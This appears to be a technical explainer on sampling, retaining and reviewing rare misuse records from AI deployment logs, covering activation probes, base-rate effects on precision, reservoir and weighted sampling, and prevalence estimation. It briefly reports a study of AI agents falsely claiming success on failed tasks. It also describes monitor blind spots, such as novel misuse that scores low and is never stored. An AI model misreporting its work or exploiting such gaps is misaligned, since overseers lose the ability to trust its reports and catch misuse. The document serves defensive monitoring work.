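# Sampling and retaining rare high-risk records from large AI deployment logs

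## Why only a few records can be kept and reviewed

Companies that serve AI models to the public keep logs of what the models receive and produce. One use of these logs is to catch misuse, such as a customer getting help with malware or a weapon. Serious misuse makes up a very small part of the logs, which are far too large for anyone to read. They are often too large even to store in full if they include the model's internal computations. An operator therefore keeps a few records and examines fewer still, commonly using an automatic score that ranks records by apparent risk. That choice determines which misuse is found and limits what anyone can later conclude about the whole log, because the records that weren't kept are gone.

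### The log, the score and the two budgets

A deployment log stores what a model in use received, produced and, if the operator captures it, computed internally. The log is made up of records, each of which the operator keeps or drops whole. A record can be a conversation, a run of an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a mail client or a web browser), or the internal data from either. ChatGPT's users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

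The internal data are activations, the vectors of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A long conversation has thousands of tokens and each vector typically has thousands of entries, so activations take up far more storage than the text.

An operator has a retention budget, which is the number of records or bytes it may keep, and a separate review budget, which is the number of kept records that people or expensive models can examine. It may well have disk space for ten million conversations but only enough reviewers to read a thousand. At two minutes each, reading all ten million would take about 333,000 hours, or more than 40,000 eight-hour shifts. Using another language model to review them is also expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction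 with a second model of comparable capability could double the cost of the service.

Their cheaper alternative is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and returns a score. The simplest kind is linear. If $x_j$ is the activation for token $j$ in a conversation of $n$ tokens, the probe computes

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right)$$

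where $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit $w$ and $b$ on conversations that already carry a label, harmful or harmless. The model has to compute the activations anyway in order to answer the user, so the only extra work is the probe's own small sum. Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, found that their best probes (more elaborate than this one) roughly matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now runs misuse probes on versions of Gemini that the public uses. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving at about a millionfold against medium-sized language models, for the somewhat different task of spotting conversations where a bad answer could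 do serious harm.

The number $s$ is an example of a risk score, which a probe or other classifier gives to each record. The score is meant to rise with the chance or severity of misuse. It is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that nine in ten records scoring 0.9 involve misuse. A risk score may not be calibrated, even if it lies between 0 and 1.

### What rarity does to a good classifier

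A classifier's recall is the share of misuse records that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged records that are misuse. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless records that it flags. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all records in the log that are misuse, and it doesn't depend on the classifier.

Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious misuse, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Its reviewers can read 1,000 conversations a day. If the operator picks those uniformly at random, they will include 0.01 cases of serious misuse a day on average, or about one every hundred days. Over the same hundred days, about 10,000 other cases would go unreviewed.

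For their laboratory study *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of unwanted behaviours that a small model shows as rarely as once in 100,000 responses. Ordinary sampling needs $1/p$ draws on average to produce one instance of a behaviour with probability $p$, so they generated 50 million responses to each prompt to get about 500 instances of the rarest ones. They could do this because a simple text pattern identified each behaviour, but nobody can check 50 million conversations for serious misuse that way.

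A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 90 of the 100 cases, along with about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations. Its precision would be just under 1%, and reviewers could read only about a tenth of the flagged conversations. If they read 1,000 of these at random, they would find about nine cases. That is about 900 times as many as they would find in the uniform sample, but it leaves about 91 of the day's 100 cases unread.

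The general formula, as Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply it to logs of agent runs, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

with $\pi$ for the base rate and FPR for the false positive rate. When $\pi$ is tiny, precision is roughly $\pi$ times the ratio of recall to FPR. Here that ratio is 900, which is impressive, but $\pi$ is 0.00001. For half of the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be near 100,000, which at 90% recall means a false positive rate of about 0.0009%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) draws the comparison with medical screening: if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

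Published test results seldom show this, because their test sets contain so much misuse. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In their own experiment, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scored a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its precision was 0.4%. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same at the hypothetical log's rate of 1 in 100,000, it would produce about 25,000 false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were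 "hard negatives", which were built to be difficult to tell from attacks.

A subtler trouble is that small test sets cannot measure the false positive rates that matter. Another detector in the same study flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, and the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate was still 0.4%. On ten million conversations that leaves room for 40,000 false flags a day. (It also turned out to be picking up on how the benchmark's authors had generated their data, so the perfect result was worth even less than it looked.)

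Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, acknowledge that misuse is much rarer in real use than in benchmarks, so they report recall under a cap on false positives to reflect reviewers' limited time. But their 10% cap would allow a million false alarms a day on the hypothetical service. McKenzie and colleagues, whose test sets were half positive by design, report that their probe has 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate. If those rates carried over to the hypothetical log, the probe would catch 43 cases and raise 100,000 false alarms. They present it as a first filter in front of a better classifier, which seems the right way to use a probe with these error rates.

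Some live services have much lower flag rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a trial, it flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. At those rates, ten million conversations would produce 5,000 and 38,000 flags respectively, still more than 1,000 reviews could cover. A flag rate alone doesn't give precision or recall, because it doesn't show how many flags were correct.

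Most true base rates are unknown, and the 1 in 100,000 above is an assumption. OpenAI has published estimates for a related problem, conversations that show signs of a mental health crisis. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking, and warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05% would be over a million messages, so even a very rare kind of event can produce far more messages than any team could review.

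### Three ways to choose

Top-k retention keeps the $k$ records with the highest risk scores. Because $k$ is fixed, the score a record needs to be kept varies with the day's traffic.

Threshold retention keeps every record whose score exceeds a fixed value. The operator can apply the rule to each record as it arrives, but cannot know in advance how many records it will keep.

A probability sample selects records at random, giving each a known, non-zero chance of selection, called its inclusion probability. These probabilities may differ between records, as long as the operator can correct for the differences afterwards.

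The difference between the first two shows on an unusual day. Suppose a new attack technique spreads and the hypothetical service has 2,000 misuse cases where it used to have 100. A top-1,000 rule has to drop at least half of them, however good the scores are. A threshold rule keeps whatever scores high enough and sends the overflow to the storage and review teams. (Finding the top $k$ in a stream without first storing all of it takes an algorithm, but not a difficult one.)

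*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that claim success on tasks they failed. A lightweight text classifier scored agent runs, and the top-scoring 10% went to human review. That 10% contained 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs in it were false alarms. The best language-model judge found 13% of the false successes when limited to the same share of runs. These results are encouraging for scoring methods that need little compute, but they imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes, some 7,000 times the base rate in the hypothetical log.

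### What the kept records are for

When the goal is to catch cases, the obvious design is to use the budget for the highest-scoring records. These records differ greatly from the rest of the log, but that does not matter for this purpose.

Flagged records alone give a biased picture of how common misuse is and whether a new safeguard has reduced it. In the hypothetical service, nearly 1% of flagged conversations are misuse, compared with 0.001% of the whole log. The share among flagged conversations also changes whenever the operator improves the classifier, even if users behave as before. A uniform sample avoids this bias, but at 1,000 records a day it would contain no misuse on 99 days in 100. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise used by the image-sharing platform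 Pinterest, which gives risky items a higher chance of being sampled and then weights the results to correct for it. The labels must also be very accurate. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless items produces about as many false violations as true ones.

Finding unknown kinds of misuse is harder than either. The ten cases a day that the hypothetical classifier misses may all be of one kind that its training data lacked. It would then keep missing them, and a review of high-scoring records would never reveal the gap. Pramod and colleagues concede that nobody can list all harmful intents in advance, and Xun and colleagues point out that a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release. Random sampling can find such records, but a uniform daily sample of 1,000 from ten million records would include one of those ten cases only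 about once in a thousand days. It works better for common patterns that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* draws on 1.5 million conversations, which is plenty for describing everyday use, but a uniform sample of that size from the hypothetical log would contain only about 15 cases of serious misuse.

The last goal is to gather training data for the next classifier, which needs examples of misuse and harmless records that resemble misuse. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it was to run, half of them positive. But to collect 16 positives by uniform sampling from the hypothetical log, reviewers would have to read 1.6 million conversations, so in practice such examples come from high-scoring records or are constructed deliberately. A set built this way can't be used to measure ordinary performance.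 OpenAI says that error rates on its own test conversations, which it selected for difficulty, do not represent average traffic.

So a design that serves one goal can fail another, and an operator with several goals will probably have to split the budget.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory covers the selection algorithms and the estimators. A proof that a weighted estimate is unbiased holds for any log that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show that a particular operator recorded the inclusion probabilities correctly or that a particular probe gives misuse high scores.

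The researchers test the probes in controlled experiments. They have labels for every example, so they can count misses as well as false alarms, which is nearly impossible on live traffic. The drawback is that they also chose the examples, including how many are positive and how hard the negatives are.

Systems measurements show how many bytes and how much time and hardware are needed to capture activations while a model serves users. They show whether a given machine can support a given retention plan, but not whether the plan keeps the right records.

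Observing deployed systems is the only way to learn about real traffic and real reviewers, but the truth is known only for the records somebody examined, and companies decide what to publish. Pinterest, for example, has run its system daily for over a year but keeps the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so Dobi and colleagues report their production results mostly in relative terms.

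## Algorithms for keeping a fixed number of records from a stream

An operator that can't store its whole log has to decide whether to keep each record as it arrives, without knowing what will come later or how many more records there will be. It can't recover a record it has dropped. The algorithms below read the stream once and always hold a correct selection from the records seen so far. Most of them give each record a number, called its key, and keep the records with the best keys. The choice of key determines whether the stored records are those with the highest risk scores, a uniform sample or something in between.

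### Top-k with a heap

For top-k retention, the key is the risk score. The operator holds the kept scores in a min-heap, a tree in which no entry is larger than the entries below it, so that the lowest kept score is always at the root. It then works as follows:

1. Store the first $k$ records and put their scores in the heap.
2. Compare each later record's score with the root.
3. If the new score is no higher, drop the new record.
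4. If it is higher, delete the root's record, put the new score at the root, and move it down the tree until the order is right again.

The comparison takes one step, and restoring the order takes at most about $\log_2 k$ steps, or ten for $k = 1{,}000$. The heap needs memory for only $k$ scores and $k$ pointers, since the records can sit on disk. The store always holds the $k$ highest scores so far, regardless of the order the records came in, unless scores tie. If a probe gives thousands of records a score that rounds to 1.000, the procedure favours whichever came first, so it's better to break ties with a random number.

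If the scores arrive in random order, record number $t$ is among the $k$ highest of the first $t$ with probability $k/t$. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of insertions:

$$k + \sum_{t=k+1}^{n} \frac{k}{t} \approx k\left(1 + \ln\frac{n}{k}\right)$$

For the hypothetical service's 10 million conversations a day and $k = 1{,}000$, that is about 10,200 insertions, over half of them within the first 100,000 conversations. Each insertion can mean writing a large record to disk, so an operator that stores activations this way writes about ten times as much data as it keeps. If scores rose steadily all day, every record after the first 1,000 would displace an earlier one, for a total of 10 million insertions.

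Under top-k retention, a record that scores below the cutoff has no chance of being kept, so the stored records aren't a probability sample of the stream.

### Uniform reservoir sampling

An operator can keep a uniform sample of $k$ records from a stream of unknown length by first storing the first $k$ records. The operator then accepts each later record, number $t+1$ in the stream, with probability $k/(t+1)$. Each accepted record replaces one of the $k$ stored records, picked at random. *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (Vitter, 1985) calls this method Algorithm R and credits it to Alan Waterman, and *Weighted Reservoir Sampling from Distributed Streams* (2019) dates it to the 1960s.

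The proof is by induction. Suppose that after $t$ records, each of them is in the store with probability $k/t$. This is true at $t = k$, when the store holds everything. The next record enters with probability $k/(t+1)$, as it should. An older record loses its place only if the new one enters and happens to replace it, which has probability

$$\frac{k}{t+1}\cdot\frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{t+1}$$

So the older record is still in the store with probability

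$$\frac{k}{t}\cdot\left(1-\frac{1}{t+1}\right) = \frac{k}{t+1}$$

and the claim holds for $t+1$ as well. A slightly longer version of the argument shows that every possible set of $k$ records is equally likely, which is the full meaning of a uniform sample.

The heap gives the same result if each record's key is a random number instead of a risk score. This is also why the expected number of insertions is the same, about 10,200 in the example.

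Algorithm R draws a random number for every record, while Vitter's faster Algorithm Z draws the number of records to skip before the next insertion. Timing formulas reported for a 1980s VAX computer imply that sampling 1,000 records from 10 million would have taken about 27 minutes with Algorithm R and under 8 seconds with Algorithm Z. Speed is hardly a concern now, but skipping also lets an operator that stores activations know before a conversation begins whether it will enter the store, and so capture activations only for the conversations that will. Top-k retention can't do this, because the score doesn't exist until the model has processed the conversation.

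### Weighted reservoir sampling

A weighted sample favours high scores without excluding low ones. Efraimidis (2010), in *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*, describes the algorithm that he and Paul Spirakis devised for it. Each record has a positive weight $w$, which could be its risk score or some function of it. To keep $m$ records, the operator draws a uniform random number $U$ between 0 and 1 for each record, computes the key

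$$v = \frac{-\ln U}{w}$$

and keeps the $m$ records with the smallest keys. A heap does the bookkeeping again, this time with the largest kept key at the root. Memory is again proportional to the number of records kept.

Take five records with weights 1, 1, 1, 10 and 100, and suppose the draws are 0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Record | Weight | Draw | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
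| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.005 |

With $m = 2$, the store starts with records 1 and 2. Record 3 doesn't enter because its key is too large. Record 4 replaces record 1, and then record 5 replaces record 4. The final sample is records 2 and 5, which includes a record with weight 1 but not the one with weight 10. The record with weight 10 would be missing from about 23% of samples drawn from these five records.

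The method works because each record's key, $-\ln U / w$, behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate $w$. The probability that a given record has the smallest key is its share of the total weight. Each remaining record then has the next smallest key with probability equal to its share of the remaining weight, and so on until $m$ records have been chosen. A record with weight $w_1$ gets a smaller key than one with weight $w_2$ with probability $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$, which is 1 in 11 for weights 1 and 10. Equal weights give a uniform sample. Raising the risk scores to a high power before using them as weights gives something close to top-k retention, so an operator can choose how strongly to favour the highest scores.

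Many descriptions instead use the key $U^{1/w}$ and keep the largest values. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders (2019), in *Communication-Efficient (Weighted) Reservoir Sampling from Fully Distributed Data Streams*, recommend the logarithmic form because it is more numerically stable. *Weighted Sampling Without Replacement from Data Streams* (2015) also warns that keys of the form $U^{1/w}$ lose accuracy in floating-point arithmetic. Risk scores can easily cause this problem. A harmless conversation with a score of 0.0005 and a draw of 0.5 has a key of 0.5 to the power of 2,000. Double precision rounds this to zero, so millions of low-scoring records would tie.

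A record with ten times the weight doesn't always have ten times the chance of being kept. In the example, the inclusion probabilities are about 7.8% for each record with weight 1, 77% for the record with weight 10 and 99.5% for the record with weight 100. Because no probability can exceed 100%, a record with 100 times the weight is only about 13 times as likely to be kept. Efraimidis distinguishes two meanings of "weight" that people often confuse. In one, a record's inclusion probability is exactly proportional to its weight. For a sample of two from records with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2, this gives 40% for each record with weight 1 and 80% for the record with weight 2. The other meaning, which the alarm method uses, gives 43.3% and 70%. Efraimidis knew of no efficient way to compute the alarm method's exact inclusion probabilities in general, but the difference between the two meanings shrinks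 when the log is much larger than the sample.

An older algorithm by M. T. Chao makes each record's chance of being kept exactly proportional to its weight. To maintain a sample of $m$ records, it accepts each new record with probability $m$ times that record's share of the total weight so far. An accepted record replaces a stored one picked uniformly at random. Efraimidis's printed sketch of the algorithm omits the factor $m$, which would make it wrong even for equal weights. If a record is so heavy that its probability would exceed 1, the algorithm keeps it with certainty until enough other weight has arrived.

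Operators who use the alarm method can still recover usable inclusion probabilities. Cohen (2015), in *Stream Sampling for Frequency Cap Statistics*, treats the smallest key among the records not kept as a threshold $\tau$. The chance that a record with weight $w$ has a key below $\tau$ is $1 - e^{-w\tau}$. Analysts need $\tau$ and the weights to make the sample represent the whole log, so the operator should save them with the records.

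*Weighted Reservoir Sampling With Replacement from Data Streams* (2024) gives a one-pass algorithm for sampling with replacement, in which one record can fill several slots. Some statistical methods require such samples, but a reviewer learns nothing new from a second copy of a conversation.

### Quotas by score band

Weights control the mix of scores only on average. An operator that wants a fixed number of records from each part of the score range can divide the range into bands (strata) and run a separate uniform reservoir in each. Total memory is the sum of the reservoir sizes, and every record within a band has the same chance of being kept.

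Nguyen, Shih and colleagues (2018), in *Variance-Optimal Offline and Streaming Stratified Random Sampling*, compare several ways to set quotas. Each band can get an equal share of the store or a share proportional to its number of records. Neyman allocation makes each quota proportional to $n_j\sigma_j$, where $n_j$ is the number of records in band $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation, within that band, of whatever the analyst wants to estimate. If every band is large enough to fill its quota, this gives the most precise estimate of the overall average.

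The best quotas for estimating misuse can be poor for catching it. The hypothetical classifier above flags about 10,090 conversations, of which 90 are misuse, and misses 10 cases among the nearly 10 million others. To estimate the total number of cases, Neyman allocation would give the flagged band only about 87 of 1,000 slots, because the unflagged band is so large that its few cases create most of the uncertainty. Those 87 slots would hold fewer than one case of misuse a day on average, while a quota of 800 for the flagged band would hold about seven.

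Neyman allocation can also assign a small band more slots than it has records. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, it assigns 917 of 1,000 slots to a stratum with only 100 items. The highest score band of a misuse log could easily be this small, so the operator needs a rule for passing the unused slots to other bands. VOILA, a method from the same paper, finds the best allocation when some strata are too small to fill their quotas. In the paper's experiments, the variance of VOILA's estimates was between 1.4 and 50 times smaller than under Neyman allocation.

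All of this is harder on a stream, because nobody knows the final size of each band in advance. *The Marriage of Incremental and Approximate Computing* (2016) describes a system that keeps a reservoir for each stratum within a moving time window and re-divides the space as traffic changes. But if a band turns out at noon to need twice its quota, the records dropped that morning can't be recovered. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this problem can't be fully avoided. With $r$ strata, any streaming method will, on some streams, have a variance that exceeds the best possible by a factor proportional to $r$. The worst case may not matter much in practice, because on real data their streaming method usually came close to the offline optimum, and processing records in batches of 100 captured most of the benefit.

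### Caps on users and near-copies

If one automated account sends 5,000 slightly different versions of the same attack prompt and all of them score above 0.99, they could by themselves fill a store that keeps only the 1,000 highest-scoring records.

A cap of $c$ records per user prevents this and is simple to add to top-k retention. When a record arrives from a user who already has $c$ records in the store, the algorithm compares it with that user's lowest-scoring record and replaces that record if the new score is higher. If the user has fewer than $c$ records in the store, the algorithm compares the new score with the lowest score in the whole store as usual. The result is exactly what the operator would get by taking each user's $c$ highest-scoring records from the full log and then keeping the top $k$ of those. With $c = 20$, a full store of 1,000 records must include records from at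 least 50 users.

A random sample can use a softer limit. Cohen's method samples users instead of single events from streams where the same user appears many times. A user's chance of selection rises with activity up to a chosen cap, then levels off. A cap of one event gives every active user the same chance, while a very high cap lets the chance keep rising with total activity.

Per-user caps don't help against someone with hundreds of accounts, so the operator may also want to limit near-identical content. Exact copies are easy to remove because a hash function (which turns a text into a short fingerprint) gives identical texts the same fingerprint, but changing one word usually changes the fingerprint completely. Chen and Zhang (2018), in *Distinct Sampling on Streaming Data with Near-Duplicates*, note that a hash function that sent all near-duplicates to one value and everything else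 to different values would take too much memory to describe. They instead represent each item as a point in space and lay a random grid over that space. The algorithm samples grid cells and counts a group of near-duplicates as sampled only if the group's first point falls in a sampled cell. It also stores nearby groups that it has rejected, so that it doesn't sample their later copies. Each group has an equal chance of being sampled, however many copies it has, and memory grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

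The guarantee is strongest when the space has few dimensions and the groups lie well apart. Numerical representations of conversations usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Chen and Zhang can extend the result to such spaces only if the groups are far enough apart. A gradual series of paraphrases has no clear gaps. So the method seems better suited to mass-produced attack prompts than to ordinary conversations on a shared topic. Under any rule, the operator should count the copies that are dropped, since 5,000 attempts from one account is itself a reason to investigate.

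### Time windows and decay

A top-k store that runs for a year fills with the year's most extreme scores. If traffic stays the same, a store of 1,000 will contain only two or three records from the latest day. The obvious remedy is to use a time window, such as starting a new top-1,000 store each day and deleting each one after a month.

But a window drops old records completely. Hentschel, Haas and Tian argue in *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management* (2019) that this causes problems when old patterns return. They cite a study of Twitter in which a sliding window missed almost a quarter of the top influencers because they had temporarily stopped posting. An attack technique that disappears for two months and then returns would pose the same problem for someone training a misuse classifier on recent records.

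Exponential decay removes old records gradually. A record's chance of still being in the sample falls as $e^{-\lambda a}$, where $a$ is its age in batches. With $\lambda = 0.058$ per batch, a record from 40 batches ago is about a tenth as likely to be in the sample as a new one. The simplest way to implement this is to accept every new record and delete each stored one with a fixed probability whenever a batch arrives. But the sample size then depends on incoming traffic, so a busy week can exceed the retention budget.

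Efraimidis suggests giving newer records higher weights in a weighted reservoir, which keeps the sample size fixed. Hentschel and colleagues object that weighted reservoirs don't control exactly how a record's chance of being in the sample decays with age, and that this chance becomes hard to calculate for old records. Their R-TBS algorithm enforces a firm limit on sample size and exact exponential decay, even when traffic varies unpredictably. Adjusted weights are probably good enough for an operator that only wants a fresh mix of cases to review, but an operator that plans to estimate trends from the sample needs exact decay.

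### Merging stores from many servers

A large service runs on many servers, each handling only part of the stream. Top-k stores are easy to merge because any record among the $k$ highest scores overall must also be among the $k$ highest on its own server. A coordinator can collect each server's top $k$ scores and keep the highest $k$. With 100 servers and $k = 1{,}000$, it compares at most 100,000 scores, and the servers need to send only the records it selects. The servers must run the same version of the probe, or their scores may not be comparable.

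The same merge works for uniform and weighted samples if every server saves the random keys. Without the keys, merging can badly bias the sample. For example, one server might handle 9 million conversations and another 1 million, with each keeping a uniform sample of 1,000. If the coordinator pools the samples and picks 1,000 at random, each conversation from the quieter server is nine times as likely to be selected as one from the busier server.

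In Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders's method, servers share a threshold instead of sending full lists. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest key so far, and each server stores only records whose keys fall below it. After each batch, the servers jointly find the new $k$-th smallest key and discard everything above it. In the running example, each of 100 servers would make about 102 insertions a day if traffic were spread evenly. In tests on up to 5,120 processor cores of a supercomputer, the method scaled well, while a version that sent candidates to a central machine did well only for small samples.

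### Mixed stores

A store can hold both the highest-scoring records and a random sample. The operator might keep the day's 900 highest-scoring conversations and a uniform reservoir of 100 drawn from the whole log. Each part has its own heap, and a record in both parts needs to be stored only once, marked as belonging to both.

The reserve will almost never contain serious misuse, but it provides a representative sample of ordinary use and harmless examples for comparison. It displaces few cases of misuse. At the average precision of the flagged conversations, 100 slots would hold about 0.9 cases a day, and the lowest-ranked slots probably hold fewer.

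A weighted reserve makes better use of the space if the goal is to find what the classifier misses. Missed cases may well score higher than typical traffic while still falling below the cutoff, so weighting by score makes them more likely to be chosen. Pinterest uses weighted reservoirs to sample content for its prevalence estimates. However, a weighted reserve will rarely include misuse that the probe scores near zero, and only uniform sampling gives those records the same chance as everything else. I expect many operators will want all three parts, with a small uniform part.

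### What makes a record informative

The heap can rank records by any number, not only the risk scores and random numbers used as keys so far. People may mean quite different things by the "most informative" records.

Selecting records with extreme scores suits an operator that wants to catch cases. However, many of those records may be familiar, and a reviewer learns little from the hundredth example of a known attack.

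Selecting records by classifier uncertainty favours those with scores near the decision boundary, which is 0.5 for a calibrated probability when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Active learning, a family of methods for choosing which examples people should label, often uses uncertainty because labels on borderline cases can improve a classifier most. However, this approach overlooks records that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. A new kind of misuse that scores 0.001 would get the same low priority as a harmless request with that score.

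Disagreement between classifiers can expose some of those mistakes. If an activation probe scores a conversation 0.9 and a classifier that reads only the text scores it 0.1, at least one of them is wrong, or they measure different things. Running the second classifier on every conversation costs money, and two classifiers trained on similar data may miss the same cases.

Novelty is the distance between a record and the records already seen, usually measured on numerical representations of their content. Ranking by novelty doesn't require a definition of misuse, so it can find kinds of misuse that nobody has labelled. But most unusual conversations are harmless, and the ranking is likely to collect odd languages, corrupted text and private jokes. The operator also has to keep updating the heap's keys, because a record's novelty drops when a similar record arrives, whereas its risk score stays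 the same.

The expected harm averted by review depends on what a reviewer can do. Reviewing a conversation that is almost certainly misuse may prevent little if the company has already closed the account, so a less certain case from an active account may be more urgent.

### Ranking by risk or by the value of review

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this last idea in a benchmark published in September 2026. They studied wrong answers from AI assistants instead of misuse. Their review value for an answer is

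$$RV = \frac{r \cdot c \cdot h}{q}$$

where $r$ is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, $c$ is how readily a reviewer could correct it, $h$ is the impact of the error and $q$ is the cost of reviewing it. Suppose one answer has a risk of 0.9 but is very hard to correct, with $c = 0.1$, and another has a risk of 0.4 with $c = 0.8$. If impact and cost are equal, their review values are 0.09 and 0.32, so the less risky answer goes first.

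The benchmark has 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. The researchers made the errors deliberately, for example by changing a number, reversing a direction or overstating the scope of a claim. They set the values of $c$ and $h$ by hand for each type of error and gave every review the same cost. A changed number got $c = 1$, because the right number is in the source table, and an overstated scope got $c = 0.09$.

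With a budget to review 20% of the answers, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0%. No method could have left fewer than 60% unreviewed, because there were 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews. Under both rankings, almost every review went to a wrong answer, so the near tie is little evidence about which ranking detects errors better.

The risk ranking and the review-value ranking selected different wrong answers for review. If only errors with a definite fix were corrected, 88.1% of wrong answers would remain after review under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the review-value ranking, which corresponds to about 43 and 102 fixable errors among the 144 reviews. In a separate comparison with a stronger risk score, multiplying by $c$ alone lowered the remaining share from 76.7% to 60.0%. Both rankings used the same risk score, so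 the improvement came entirely from the change in priorities.

However, when Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, the review-value ranking did worse than the risk ranking, at 0.668 against 0.549 (lower is better). It put nearly all the changed numbers up for review but, in the run they broke down by error type, none of the 60 overstated claims, even though they had assigned overstated claims twice the impact. Its advantage on fixable errors also depends on the hand-set values. Adding 0.2 to the numbers behind $c$ made it slightly worse than the risk ranking on those errors, and random changes of up to 0.3 reversed the result in about 16% of trials.

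These results support the general distinction between a risk score and a review priority, but they don't show that review-value ranking would work on a misuse log. No human reviewers took part in the main test, and a fixed rule decided which errors were fixable. Even in a check with fewer errors, 5% of the answers were wrong, which is 5,000 times the base rate in the hypothetical log. With 100 misuse cases and 1,000 reviews a day, the main waste would be reading harmless conversations, which was barely a problem in the 20% test.

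The treatment of overstated claims is the most worrying result for anyone adapting the method to misuse. A new kind of misuse is likely to get a low value of $c$ simply because nobody has worked out how to respond to it, and reviewers would then keep getting familiar cases. Review value therefore seems better suited to ordering a review queue than to deciding what to store. An operator that finds a mistake in its values can re-rank stored records but can't recover deleted ones.

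## Estimating how common misuse is from a selected sample

An operator can estimate how many cases of misuse the whole log contained from the cases it found in a reviewed sample, but only if it knows how likely each reviewed record was to be selected. A record with a one in ten thousand chance of selection represents about ten thousand records, while one that was certain to be selected represents only itself.

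### Inverse-probability weighting

Let $y_i$ be 1 if record $i$ is misuse and 0 if it is harmless, so that a log of $N$ records contains $T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$ cases. Let $\pi_i$ be the record's inclusion probability and $S$ the set of sampled records. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) introduced the standard estimator in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*:

$$\hat T = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

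Each misuse case found in the sample counts as $1/\pi_i$ cases, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that record $i$ was selected. Dividing the total by $N$, the number of records in the log, gives an estimate of the prevalence. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* calls $1/\pi_i$ the design weight.

To see why the estimator is unbiased, let $\delta_i$ be 1 if record $i$ enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The sum can then run over the whole log:

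$$E[\hat T] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} E[\delta_i]\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = T$$

Only $\delta_i$ is random, and its average is $\pi_i$ by definition. The proof assumes that every case of misuse had some chance of selection and that the operator knows that chance for the cases it finds. Even a useless risk score doesn't bias the estimate, though it does make it noisier.

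The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator does the same job when the operator samples with replacement. If each of $n$ draws picks record $i$ with probability $q_i$, and $i_j$ is the record that draw $j$ picks, the estimate is

$$\hat T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{y_{i_j}}{q_{i_j}}$$

A single draw has the expected value $\sum_i q_i \cdot y_i/q_i = T$, and so does the average of $n$ draws. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* describes an estimator of this form for YouTube videos that break the site's rules. The estimator can also measure the share of views that go to such videos if each video is weighted by its views. When the log is much larger than the sample, the same record is rarely drawn twice, and the two estimators give nearly the same result.

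An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in a single sample. In the five-record example of weighted reservoir sampling above, the store kept records 2 and 5, and the smallest rejected key was 0.120. Cohen's formula gives record 2, which has weight 1, an inclusion probability of about 11.3%, and record 5 one of almost 100%. Adding the inverses of these probabilities gives an estimate of $8.8 + 1 = 9.8$ records in the stream, when there were five. Other draws give estimates that are too low, and the average over all possible draws is exactly five.

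### Why a top-k store can't be weighted

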